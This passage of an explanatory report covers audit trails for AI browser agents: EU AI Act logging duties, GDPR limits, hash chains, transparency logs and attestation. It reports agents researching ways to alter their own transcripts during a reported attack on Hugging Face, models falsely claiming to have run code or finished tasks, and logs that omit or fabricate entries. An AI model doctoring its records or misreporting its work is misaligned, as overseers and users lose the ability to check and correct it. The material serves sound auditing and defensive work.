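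The format has no clear place to record the flight user's approval. An escalation record can show that the agent asked the user to approve the payment, but none of the seven kinds of event covers the answer. A decision record is for the agent's autonomous decisions, and the "human_override" field is for human interventions. A developer could put an ordinary "yes" in either, but two developers might choose differently, and an auditor's program that looked for approvals in only one place would miss those recorded in the other.

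The privacy rules also bar raw inputs and outputs from the records, and the parameters of a tool call appear only as a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data that changes if the data changes. An auditor therefore could not check from the mandatory fields alone whether the agent stayed within the 200-euro limit. The optional cost field might contain the amount, but Sharif defines that field as an estimate. To check the fare conditions, the auditor would need the original page, which the draft allows a company to keep in a separate system linked by the record's ID. The fingerprint can then confirm that nobody has swapped the page, so the format works best as an index to evidence stored elsewhere.

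Sharif's own example also needs correction. One record is supposed to have been written before a sanctions check, yet it states how long the check took (145 milliseconds). The session ID does not follow the pattern the draft prescribes. These are small errors in a working document, but they suggest that nobody has run the example through the validation program the draft describes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

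The logging duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk AI systems. Companies must comply if they are providers or deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so the flight user has none of these duties.

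| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under its own control for the same minimum period |

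Under Articles 19 and 26, other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Article 12 opens with a general duty to allow automatic recording, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The second paragraph, in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and supporting the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

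Only the third paragraph lists specific contents for the logs. In the copy published by DATUREX, these are the start and end of each use, the reference database the system checked its input against, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The list applies to the systems in point 1(a) of Annex III, which are remote biometric identification systems such as face recognition in a public place.

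For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events matter. Article 12 does not prescribe a format, mention approvals or require protection against alteration. Its purposes concern the system's safety, so a log might satisfy Article 12 without showing which fare an agent selected for a particular user. The six-month minimum could also be too short for travel. Airlines sell many tickets more than six months before departure, so a provider could delete the log before the passenger reached the airport and discovered a mistake.

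These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force three days later and moved the start date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, *Digital Omnibus on AI* extends the deadline by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

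### The draft's account of the Act

Sharif presents the Agent Audit Trail as a way to comply with Article 12. The August version includes a compliance checklist, much of which does not match the Act.

| What the draft claims | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications | Article 12(2) lists the purposes of logging and contains no such duty |
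| Article 12(1)(a) to (d) lists four things that a log must contain | The list is in Article 12(3) and covers only remote biometric identification |
| Article 12 sets the six-month minimum | Articles 19 and 26 set it |
| Article 12(4) deals with credit institutions | Article 12 has three paragraphs, and Articles 19 and 26 cover financial institutions |
| The logging duties apply from August 2026 | They apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

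The first error may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which said that logging capabilities should conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The adopted Act does not say this. The last error is a failure to update the text, since Sharif published the August version more than three weeks after the Omnibus entered into force.

A company that relied on the checklist could keep the wrong records for a face recognition system. The draft assigns the "reference database" to the fields for the agent's ID, version and model. In face recognition, that database is the collection of faces with which the system compares a new image, and none of those fields identifies it. For the input that produced a match, the draft uses a fingerprint, although the Act refers to the input data. A regulator might accept a fingerprint if the company kept the image elsewhere, but the fingerprint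 alone would not let anyone see the face again.

The timestamps, sessions and error records in Sharif's format would still help with the monitoring that the second paragraph of Article 12 requires. But a provider would have to compare its own system with the Act, because filling in the format's fields does not establish compliance.

### Is a consumer browser agent high-risk?

An AI agent that acts on websites is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act if its provider offers it for general use. A system is high-risk mainly if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III or forms part of a product covered by certain safety laws. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Booking a flight, filling a shopping basket and comparing hotels are not among them.

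Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The possibility of misuse does not by itself make an agent high-risk. It can still be hard to tell from an agent's actions whether it is high-risk. For example, an agent that fills in a loan application for a consumer works on a credit website but does not assess anybody's credit. The bank's scoring program does, so the bank's system may be high-risk while the agent is not.

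The answer changes if a recruitment firm tells the same agent to open 300 applicants' profiles and rank them, because Annex III covers systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes a general AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The firm might then have to ensure that the agent keeps suitable logs, even though another company built the agent and runs the browser. Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under a company's own control, so the firm would have to arrange access to the rest by contract.

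Annex III also has exceptions, including one for systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, which might cover copying applicants' names from a website into a spreadsheet. The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, so one that ranks applicants would not qualify.

The AI Act most likely gives the flight user no log. A large payment or a lack of supervision would not change this, because neither is a test in Annex III. The user depends on what the provider chooses to record and on what consumer, contract or data protection law lets them request.

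### Standards on AI logging

Technical standards could eventually specify what Article 12 leaves open. The EU can recognise a European standard as a harmonised standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. If a provider follows that standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in another way, but it would have to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

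ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Delays in finishing the standards were one of the European Commission's reasons for proposing to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems.

Sharif's draft describes both standards unreliably. It calls ISO/IEC 24970 a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 5338. It also describes prEN 18229-1 as a standard on transparency and leaves logging out of the title. A developer preparing for the AI Act therefore can't rely on the draft's claims about these standards as evidence that its records would conform to them.

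### Personal data in a log

The more a log helps to settle a dispute, the more it is likely to reveal about the user. A full record of the flight booking would contain the passenger's name and date of birth, and perhaps a passport number. Screenshots also capture whatever else was on the screen. If that included a message from a friend, the log would hold personal data about someone who never used the agent.

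Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may process only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose (data minimisation), and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The AI Act's logging duties do not remove these limits, and a provider whose agent falls outside those duties cannot cite them to justify keeping a log.

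A company has to decide what a log is for before it can decide what to leave out. To settle a dispute about a fare, it needs the price, the fare conditions and the text of the approval request, but almost never the passport number. To debug a broken form, it may need the name of the field that failed but not what the user typed into it. Possible future use is a weak argument for keeping data under the GDPR because it would justify keeping everything.

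Redaction removes or masks personal data in a record. A recorder can mask passwords and card numbers before it stores anything, so no employee or thief can find them later. It can also save the relevant part of the page outline instead of a full screenshot. But automatic redaction can remove too much or too little. A filter that hides every amount of money would hide the price the user needs to prove, and a filter that searches only text would miss a name inside an image.

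A company can avoid some of these problems by keeping a plain list of actions for a long time and storing the screenshots separately, for a shorter time and with fewer people allowed to open them. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, so a booking with 30 records would need at most 60 kilobytes, often less than one screenshot. The list also contains little private information. Once the screenshots are deleted, though, the company can no longer show what the fare conditions were.

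Replacing data with fingerprints (hashes) protects it less than Sharif suggests. The draft states that nobody can reverse a fingerprint to recover the original. The calculation itself can't be reversed, but anyone who knows roughly what the original looked like can compute the fingerprint of every possibility and look for a match. If the only unknown part were a nine-digit passport number, an ordinary computer could try all billion possibilities in minutes. Adding a long secret value before computing the fingerprint would prevent this, but the draft does not require it. Sharif acknowledges elsewhere that personal data can remain personal data "even in hashed form".

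People can also ask a company to erase their data under Article 17 of the GDPR. Deleting a record would break the hash chain, so Sharif's draft replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's ID, its time and the reason for deletion. The tombstone also stores the old record's fingerprint so that a checking program can accept the gap. The draft also recommends keeping a fingerprint of the full content, to prove that the content once existed. If the content is short or predictable, this fingerprint could leave the person identifiable after the erasure. It would also be weak evidence, because a user's own screenshot of the same page would be a different file with a different fingerprint.

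The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to keep by law or to defend a legal claim. A provider could refuse to delete the record of a payment that the user is disputing. The user may also want the record kept, since deleting an embarrassing conversation could destroy the only evidence of what they told the agent to buy.

Providers' published retention periods usually cover conversations and browsing data, and they vary widely. In January 2025, OpenAI said it could keep deleted screenshots and browsing history from Operator, a browser agent it has since withdrawn, for up to 90 days. Anthropic's consumer terms, announced in August 2025, set retention at five years for users who allow training on their chats and 30 days for others. In 2025, Google kept Gemini Apps Activity for 18 months by default, and users could change this to three or 36 months.

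These periods were set for product features, safety checks and model training, so even the longest does not guarantee a usable audit trail. A conversation history kept for five years would include the instruction to buy a refundable ticket, but perhaps not the page on which the agent chose the fare. The user could keep their own copy of the approval screen and the fare conditions, for example by taking a screenshot before pressing "approve". The GDPR does not restrict keeping such copies for purely personal use.

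## How to show that a log has not been altered

A user's screenshot of the approval page may show a different fare from the provider's log. The provider can use cryptography to prove that nobody has altered the log, but an unaltered log can still be wrong. Evidence integrity, one of the five conditions for an auditable system, concerns only what happens to an entry after the recorder has written it. To settle a dispute, a log needs four properties, any of which can fail while the other three hold.

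| Property | Meaning | How it could fail in the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the recorder wrote them | An employee corrects a wrong time in an old entry |
| Complete | Every relevant action has an entry | The recorder never logs the second fare selection |
| True | The entries match what happened | The recorder writes "refundable" when the agent selects a non-refundable fare |
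| Attributable | The entries show who did what | The agent and the user share an account, so either could have approved the payment |

Zhao (2026) gives an invented case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* in which a firm's agent sends documents by email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the mail gateway, a server that all such emails pass through, lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email in a way that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. An auditor cannot tell which of these happened without another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email.

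Commercial products have had incomplete logs too. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that had let its workplace assistant, Copilot, read files without leaving a full audit entry, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, failed to log four kinds of administrative action in September 2025. Microsoft fixed this, but two of the four later went missing from some logs again.

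### The hash chain

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which only accepts new entries. It guards against accidental changes and tampering by staff with limited access. However, the company that runs the storage can usually lift the restriction, or copy the entries to a new store and leave some out. A customer who receives only the entries would not notice.

A hash chain makes some changes visible in the entries themselves. It relies on a hash function, which computes the fingerprint, or hash, of a piece of data. A common function, SHA-256, produces hashes of 64 characters. In a chain, the hash of each record depends on the hash of the record before it:

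hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the content of record i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the recorder joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. Each record also stores the previous record's hash, hᵢ₋₁. The first record has no predecessor, so it stores zeros instead.

The table shows a chain of five records from the flight booking, with invented hashes of four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash after a rebuild |
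|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a refundable fare under 200 euros | 0000 | a1f3 | a1f3 |
| 2 | Agent opens the fare conditions | a1f3 | 7c20 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Agent selects the 189-euro fare, non-refundable | 7c20 | d94e | 58b1 |
| 4 | User approves the payment | d94e | 30fa | c672 |
| 5 | Agent pays 189 euros | 30fa | e6b7 | 1d05 |

Suppose an employee of the provider changes "non-refundable" to "refundable" in record 3, so that the booking site appears to have sold the wrong ticket. The hash of record 3 is now 58b1, but record 4 still stores the old hash, d94e. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Record 5 still stores the correct hash of record 4, because the employee changed neither record.

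The employee can repair the broken link by writing 58b1 into record 4. That changes the hash of record 4 to c672, which doesn't match the 30fa stored in record 5. So the employee writes c672 into record 5, which changes the hash of record 5 to 1d05. Record 5 is the last one, so every link now matches. This takes a fraction of a second and requires no secret, so anyone who holds the whole log and can write to it can rebuild the chain.

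The five records now contain no sign of the change. The only way to detect it is to compare the latest hash, 1d05, with the original, e6b7, which is no longer in the provider's log. If someone outside the company stored e6b7 on the day of the booking, the rebuilt chain will fail the comparison. This one hash protects all five records. Without it, the employee could alter the amount in record 5, or delete the record, without rebuilding anything.

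### An outside witness

Halo-record is an open-source Python package that builds such a chain. According to Zorz (*Halo-record*, 2026), it runs inside an agent and writes a line for each tool call, model call, approval or access to data. It stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw values. A customer can check the chain without a key, an account or the vendor's permission.

Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, deals with rebuilt chains by adding a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the operator later deletes a day's records and rebuilds the chain, neither the count nor the hash will match what the witness stored. A witness run by the vendor would prove nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a witness service, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but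 the five-record example supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 he said most adopters were engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

The witness only partly solves the problem of missing records, although Zorz presents it as the answer. It exposes the removal of records that existed when it last stored its figures, but the operator can still rewrite anything added since then. If the recorder never wrote an entry for the second fare selection, the witness would count the other entries and find nothing wrong.

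### Keys and signatures

A recorder can make the chain harder to rebuild by including a secret key in each hash. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each keyed hash covers the record's number, its content and the previous keyed hash. The paper reports that the check detected all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs, which used five methods. None of the methods removed the final entry or gave the attacker the key. A provider that holds the key could rebuild the chain as easily as if the hashes had no key. An auditor also needs the key to check the hashes, and could then forge entries too.

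A digital signature avoids this second problem with a pair of keys. The recorder signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. But the provider can still change record 3, rebuild the chain and sign it again.

Signatures help the user more if someone outside the provider receives a copy early. Suppose the provider emails the user a signed copy of record 3 on the day of the booking and later produces a different version with an equally valid signature. The user can then show that someone with the provider's key signed both. The signatures don't reveal which employee made the change, or whether the user or someone else pressed "approve".

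### Merkle trees and transparency logs

To check record 3 against the stored hash e6b7, an auditor also needs records 4 and 5. In a log with thousands of records, that could mean handing over a lot of other people's data. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof. For four records, the recorder first computes a hash of each (L₁ to L₄), then combines them in pairs:

N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

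Root = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

To prove that record 3 belongs to the tree, the provider gives the auditor the record, L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes the record to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, and combines that with N₁₂ to get the root. If the result matches a root stored elsewhere, record 3 is unchanged. The auditor does not need to see any other record. For a tree of 1,024 records, the proof needs only ten hashes.

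A transparency log is an append-only register, often run by another party, that uses such proofs. A company submits a signed record, or just its hash, and gets back a receipt. The IETF defines a receipt as a signed object that carries one or more proofs about the register. According to a draft from the IETF (2025), these can include a proof that an entry is in the register and a proof that the register is append-only. The second proof matters because the register's operator could otherwise rebuild its records, just as the provider could.

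*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), describes how to run such services. The IETF has since published it as RFC 9943, which gives it a standing that Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft lacks.

Once the provider has a receipt for record 3, it cannot credibly deny that the record existed in that form when it was registered. But if an employee changed the fare before registration, the receipt would cover the false version. Registering records promptly leaves less time for such changes. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) also advise companies that need protection against a dishonest register to use several registers and check that they agree. Their document, like Sharif's, is an individual draft.

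### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence of which software was running, and how it was configured, when a recorder made an entry. Typically, a security chip or a protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the hardware's manufacturer has certified. The auditor then compares this hash with the hash of a version whose code someone has inspected. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which records how the computer started and how its software was configured.

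*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent log to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by its manufacturer. It proposes using both. The log records who authorised an action and why, and the attestation shows that the system writing the log was the one the operator claimed to use.

An auditor uses attestation to check whether a record is authentic, and a transparency log to check whether it existed as claimed. Suppose the flight agent's provider installs a modified recorder that leaves out approvals, then registers every remaining entry at once. All the receipts are valid, but the attestation shows that the recorder is not the inspected version. Or suppose a genuine recorder logs two fare selections and the provider shows the auditor only the earlier one. That entry's attestation is valid, but an auditor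 who can search the transparency log will find the later entry.

Even a record with both kinds of evidence can be false. If the booking site labels a non-refundable fare as refundable, a recorder that works correctly will copy the wrong label.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. For each action, the prototype records what the model proposed, which rules a program checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the sources the agent had used, the versions of the agent's software and any delegation from another agent. The approval field includes the approver's identity, the time and the prompt the approver saw. This would help the flight user, whose approval has no clear place in Sharif's format.

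The recorder encrypts the full content and stores it separately, so the hash chain contains only small records with a fingerprint of that content. In the main tests it grouped every 100 events into an epoch and computed their Merkle root, Mₜ. It then linked each epoch to the one before:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The system publishes the 32-byte result, Rₜ, on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. This step, called anchoring, takes the place of a witness, so the disputing parties do not have to agree beforehand on a register or timestamping service they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who have already agreed on an auditor.

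The threat model is an attacker who takes over the agent's computer and then tampers with the log. The attacker may edit, delete or reorder entries, or fork the log by giving different people different versions of the history. The system is meant to protect entries made before the takeover, but later ones may be false from the start. The most recent entries are also exposed until the next anchoring, for up to 100 seconds at one event per second.

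The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows how often each version of the system detected it.

| Tampering | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last event because, like record 5 in the flight example, it has no record after it. The fork results matter most when the operator is under suspicion, because an employee could change record 3 and rebuild the rest of the chain. This creates a fork, which only anchoring revealed. The other rows describe an attacker who leaves the chain broken.

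Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. The added delay is therefore about 27 microseconds, although the paper describes the whole 48 as added delay. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These prices are rough estimates because they combine measurements from a test network with assumed fees.

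Most of the test data was synthetic. The real data consisted of 38 events from five coding tasks, none of which involved an approval. The paper also did not test anchoring against signed summaries or a transparency log.

Even with a blockchain, the flight user would still depend on the provider, who holds the encrypted content and the proofs. If the provider loses the content, the published hash proves only that a log existed. The provider could also delay anchoring. The system is explicitly not designed to guarantee a complete log, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest making a bypass harder by attesting the program that the agent's tool calls pass through, but they have not built this.

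### Why the recorder should be independent of the agent

All these protections start with whatever the recorder wrote. If the agent or the program around it writes the log, a fault or attack that affects the agent's work can also affect the log. The agent may also have a reason to tamper with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It reports that agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts.

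*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested logs that are false from the start. The researchers modified the coding agent Aider so that it left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. Aider's own hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs. A separate ledger, which the agent could not write to, exposed the false record every time.

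The ledger logged the processes the agent's software started, the files it changed, and all its traffic with the model. A script then compared the ledger with the agent's record. An entry found only in the ledger pointed to an omission, and an entry found only in the agent's record pointed to a fabrication or a rewritten message.

In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before running three coding agents with a model they had not used before. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also found that unmodified SWE-agent had left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

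Reading the log more carefully did not reliably reveal alterations. In a related test, one AI model identified 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

An agent's log can show one payment even if the agent made a second, unapproved payment and never logged it. Zhao shows that better analysis of the log cannot solve this problem, because an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict whether or not the second payment happened. The auditor therefore cannot safely confirm that the user approved every payment. Signatures and a witness don't help, because they cover the same entries. One proven violation would disprove the provider's claim that every payment was approved, but confirming the claim requires evidence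 that would have revealed any violation.

The same applies to approvals. In another part of Zhao's invented case, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has none for that email. The firm's policy requires one, so the email breaks the policy despite the logged confirmation.

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software. They used a language model to judge the frameworks. A second model also found none that qualified, though it gave one partial credit.

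A log's independence depends on who runs the recorder, as with the gateway in Sharif's draft. Dai and colleagues checked their own ledger against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched. That check would be weaker if one company ran both the agent and the model. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture cannot help if all the parties collude, or if a service refuses to record what happened.

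The ledger tests also covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes. A similar ledger for a browser agent might have to record the pages the agent loads and the forms it submits, including the user's personal data. In the flight booking, the user's bank already keeps a record that the agent's provider cannot edit. That record can show whether the agent paid once or twice, but probably not whether the fare was refundable.

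## What users can see of an agent's actions

The bank's record shows the user one payment for the flight. The user depends mostly on the agent's own product for everything else about the booking. Its screens offer five views of the agent's work, each with different information.

| View | Question it can answer | What the flight user could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | What is the agent doing now, and should I stop it? | Anything that happens while the user looks away |
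| Work log | Which steps did the agent's software report? | The content of the pages, such as the fare conditions |
| Later history | Which sites did the agent visit, and when? | What it clicked or typed there |
| Confirmation request | What did the agent ask permission to do? | Details missing from the request, such as the refund rules |
| Closing report | What does the agent claim to have achieved? | Whether the claim is true |

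### Watching the agent work

In Chrome, auto browse starts by showing the user a plan. The user checks that it matches the request and clicks "Start Task". An icon then marks the tab Gemini is working in, and the work log lists each step as it happens. The user can click "Take over task", do some steps by hand and give the task back. If Gemini needs help, a notification appears at the top of the browser.

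A live view protects users only while they are looking at it. Jacobs writes in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that users do not need to monitor the process, because Chrome alerts them when a task is finished or needs their permission. But Google tells users to be extra watchful when a task is important or involves a site with financial, legal or medical information. Someone who watches every click of a flight booking saves little time by delegating it. Relying on alerts saves more time, but an alert appears only if the software detects that something needs attention, and mistaking a non-refundable fare for a refundable one gives the software no reason to alert the user.

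OpenAI has tried to make users watch its agents on sensitive sites. ChatGPT agent, which the company has since withdrawn, had a "watch mode" that required supervision on certain sites. It paused the agent when the user became inactive, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes a similar safeguard in the Atlas browser, where the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching.

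Software can detect that a user has switched to another tab or stopped moving the mouse, but it can't easily tell whether a user who is still there has read the fare conditions. Watch mode also prevents the agent from working while the user is away, which is one of the main attractions of a remote agent. OpenAI's guide to its current cloud browser does not describe a watch mode. The task runs in the background, and OpenAI relies on pauses for sign-ins, missing information and confirmations.

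### What remains after the task

Chrome's history marks the sites Gemini visited. *Google is adding a dedicated Chrome history tab* (Cubbins, August 2026) reported that Google was testing a separate Gemini tab that would log actions such as file downloads and password fills. This would be closer to an audit trail than a list of sites, because it would record some of what the agent did on them.

It is unclear whether the tab ever reached ordinary users. Three months later, *Google Chrome is working on 3 new filters* (Oberoi, 2026) described a different design, a "Who browsed" filter that separates the user's visits from Gemini's. The filter had appeared in Chrome's Dev and Canary test versions, but Oberoi could not see it even after switching on the experimental settings. Google had announced nothing about it.

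The filter would help the flight user find the two booking sites quickly, but not the fare that the agent selected. It might also work less well when the agent and the user share a visit. If Gemini fills in the passenger form and the user then takes over the same tab to pay, a label naming only one of them would be misleading.

OpenAI's desktop app gives more detail when the agent uses site tools, the ready-made commands that some websites offer. The conversation shows these tool uses in order, which would help a user check whether the agent looked up the fare conditions before it booked. A "Sources" view groups them by website, which would make it quicker to find all the tool uses on one booking site. Clicking an arrow in the address bar also leads to a list of recently used tools.

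Users can lose their browsing history when a company retires the product that holds it. OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* explains that the browsing history does not transfer automatically to another browser, and that the company can't guarantee recovery of data that users didn't export. ChatGPT conversations are stored separately and remain available, so someone disputing a purchase that Atlas made in July might still have their instruction but not the browser's data.

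Microsoft has a more ambitious goal for agents that run on Windows. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and that Windows should be able to verify these with a "tamper-evident audit log". An agent's actions should also be distinguishable from the user's, which is easier because each agent gets its own account. These are principles for an experimental feature, and Microsoft does not describe a finished log that a customer could open. If Microsoft builds one, Windows could be used to check other companies' agents. The check would be less independent for Copilot Actions, because Microsoft makes both that agent and Windows.

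Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building workplace agents, already offers detailed records. Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, reports that it provides a map of the agent's activity, which helps to locate a faulty step, and a separate transcript. For some tasks in which the agent operates a screen, the transcript may include a record of steps and screenshots. These depend on how the organisation has configured the product, so a company that wants to rely on them has to check before staff start using the agent. It also has to decide who may open the screenshots, which can contain names and confidential information.

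| Product | What the user can see | How long it lasts | Can the user export it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's work log | Each step as the agent works | Google describes it only for the task itself | Google describes no export |
| Chrome's history | Sites that Gemini visited | Until it expires or the user deletes it | Synced history, through Google's general data download |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Progress, confirmation requests and sometimes screenshots | Depends on the conversation and the user's data settings | Conversations, through ChatGPT's general export, but OpenAI describes no separate action log |
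| ChatGPT's site tools | Tool uses in order and by website | Recent tools while the page is open, the rest with the conversation | As for the cloud browser |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Reasoning, actions and screenshots | Until the user deleted the conversation | Logs for business customers left out individual actions |
| Windows agents | Microsoft's principles call for a verifiable log | The principles set no period | The principles set no format |
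| Copilot Studio | Activity map, transcript and, in some set-ups, steps and screenshots | Depends on the organisation's settings | Depends on what the organisation records |

An exported conversation does not necessarily include the agent's actions. The AI Agent Index, a survey of agents on the market, lists a visible trace of ChatGPT agent's reasoning and actions "documenting all activity". But an employer that collected the compliance logs would not have received the individual actions.

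The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 agents. It found that most developers publish little about safety, and that for many business agents the public information does not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs. The records may be missing or merely undocumented. Either way, customers comparing products may not be able to learn from the products' websites what evidence would be available after a mistake.

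### Why "done" does not prove that a task is done

The model writes an agent's closing report from the material available to it. Suppose the program around the model clicks the button to pay and returns "OK". This result shows that the program clicked the button, but the model has not yet received a booking confirmation. If it writes "I have booked your flight", that is an inference, and the card payment may have failed.

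Models have also reported actions that never took place. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and sometimes defended the claim when the user questioned it. Newer models may do this less often, but Google still warns that Gemini might say a task is done when it is not.

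Email shows how much the word "done" can hide. Libnanews distinguishes a draft, a request to send and a message that has actually gone out:

- A draft exists in the mailbox, and nobody else has received it. The user can open it and check the recipient and the attachment.
- A send request means that the agent pressed "Send" or called the equivalent command. The mail service may still refuse the message, for instance because the attachment is too large.
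- A sent message is one that the mail service has accepted. It normally appears among the sent items.

The agent's log can show that it asked the email service to send a message, but the user has to check the mailbox to find out whether the service accepted it. Libnanews points out that a message in the sent folder may remain unread or be rejected later by the recipient's server. A user who approved the email beforehand knows what the agent was allowed to send, but not whether it was sent.

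A flight booking goes through similar stages. The agent completes a form, presses the button to pay, and receives a booking reference from the site. After the agent presses the button, the bank may still decline the card or someone else may take the last seat. The reference on the booking site is better evidence than the agent's report, although it still has to be for the right fare.

A false report of failure can cost the user just as much, because they may try again and end up with two tickets. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier version of its cloud browser guide that the final screenshot could be blank even though the task had succeeded, and that on iPhones a task could look paused after the user had approved an action. OpenAI told users to check the linked source or result before retrying. That version of the browser couldn't make payments, but it could fill in public forms,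 so a user who took a blank screenshot to mean the task had failed might have sent a business the same request twice.

Tasks can also stop halfway. An agent moving 100 files might lose its connection after 60. If it starts again without checking the folder, it may create duplicates or change some files twice. A useful closing report would state that 60 files had moved and that it was unclear whether the 61st had, because either "done" or "failed" would be inaccurate.

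Sometimes the result looks right but is not. In another example from Libnanews, an association asks an agent to tidy a table of members' contributions. The total is correct afterwards, but the agent has replaced a formula with its current result, so the total will be wrong once someone adds a payment. The user could find this by comparing the new file with a copy of the original. The agent can list the differences, but its statement that it deleted no rows is much weaker evidence than a comparison of the members' identifiers before and after.

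Libnanews suggests keeping three things for a small office's tasks: a copy of the starting state, the receipt or version the application recorded, and a list of exceptions for someone to review. The suggestion is not based on a test. For the flight, these would be the saved fare page, the booking confirmation, and a note of anything the agent could not settle, such as an ambiguous fare label.

### How far to trust the agent's stated reasons

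Some products show the model's reasoning next to its actions. This reasoning is also text the model wrote, and it may not describe what caused an action. The flight user might find the sentence "I chose the 189-euro fare because it is refundable," but that would not be enough to conclude that the agent had misread the fare conditions.

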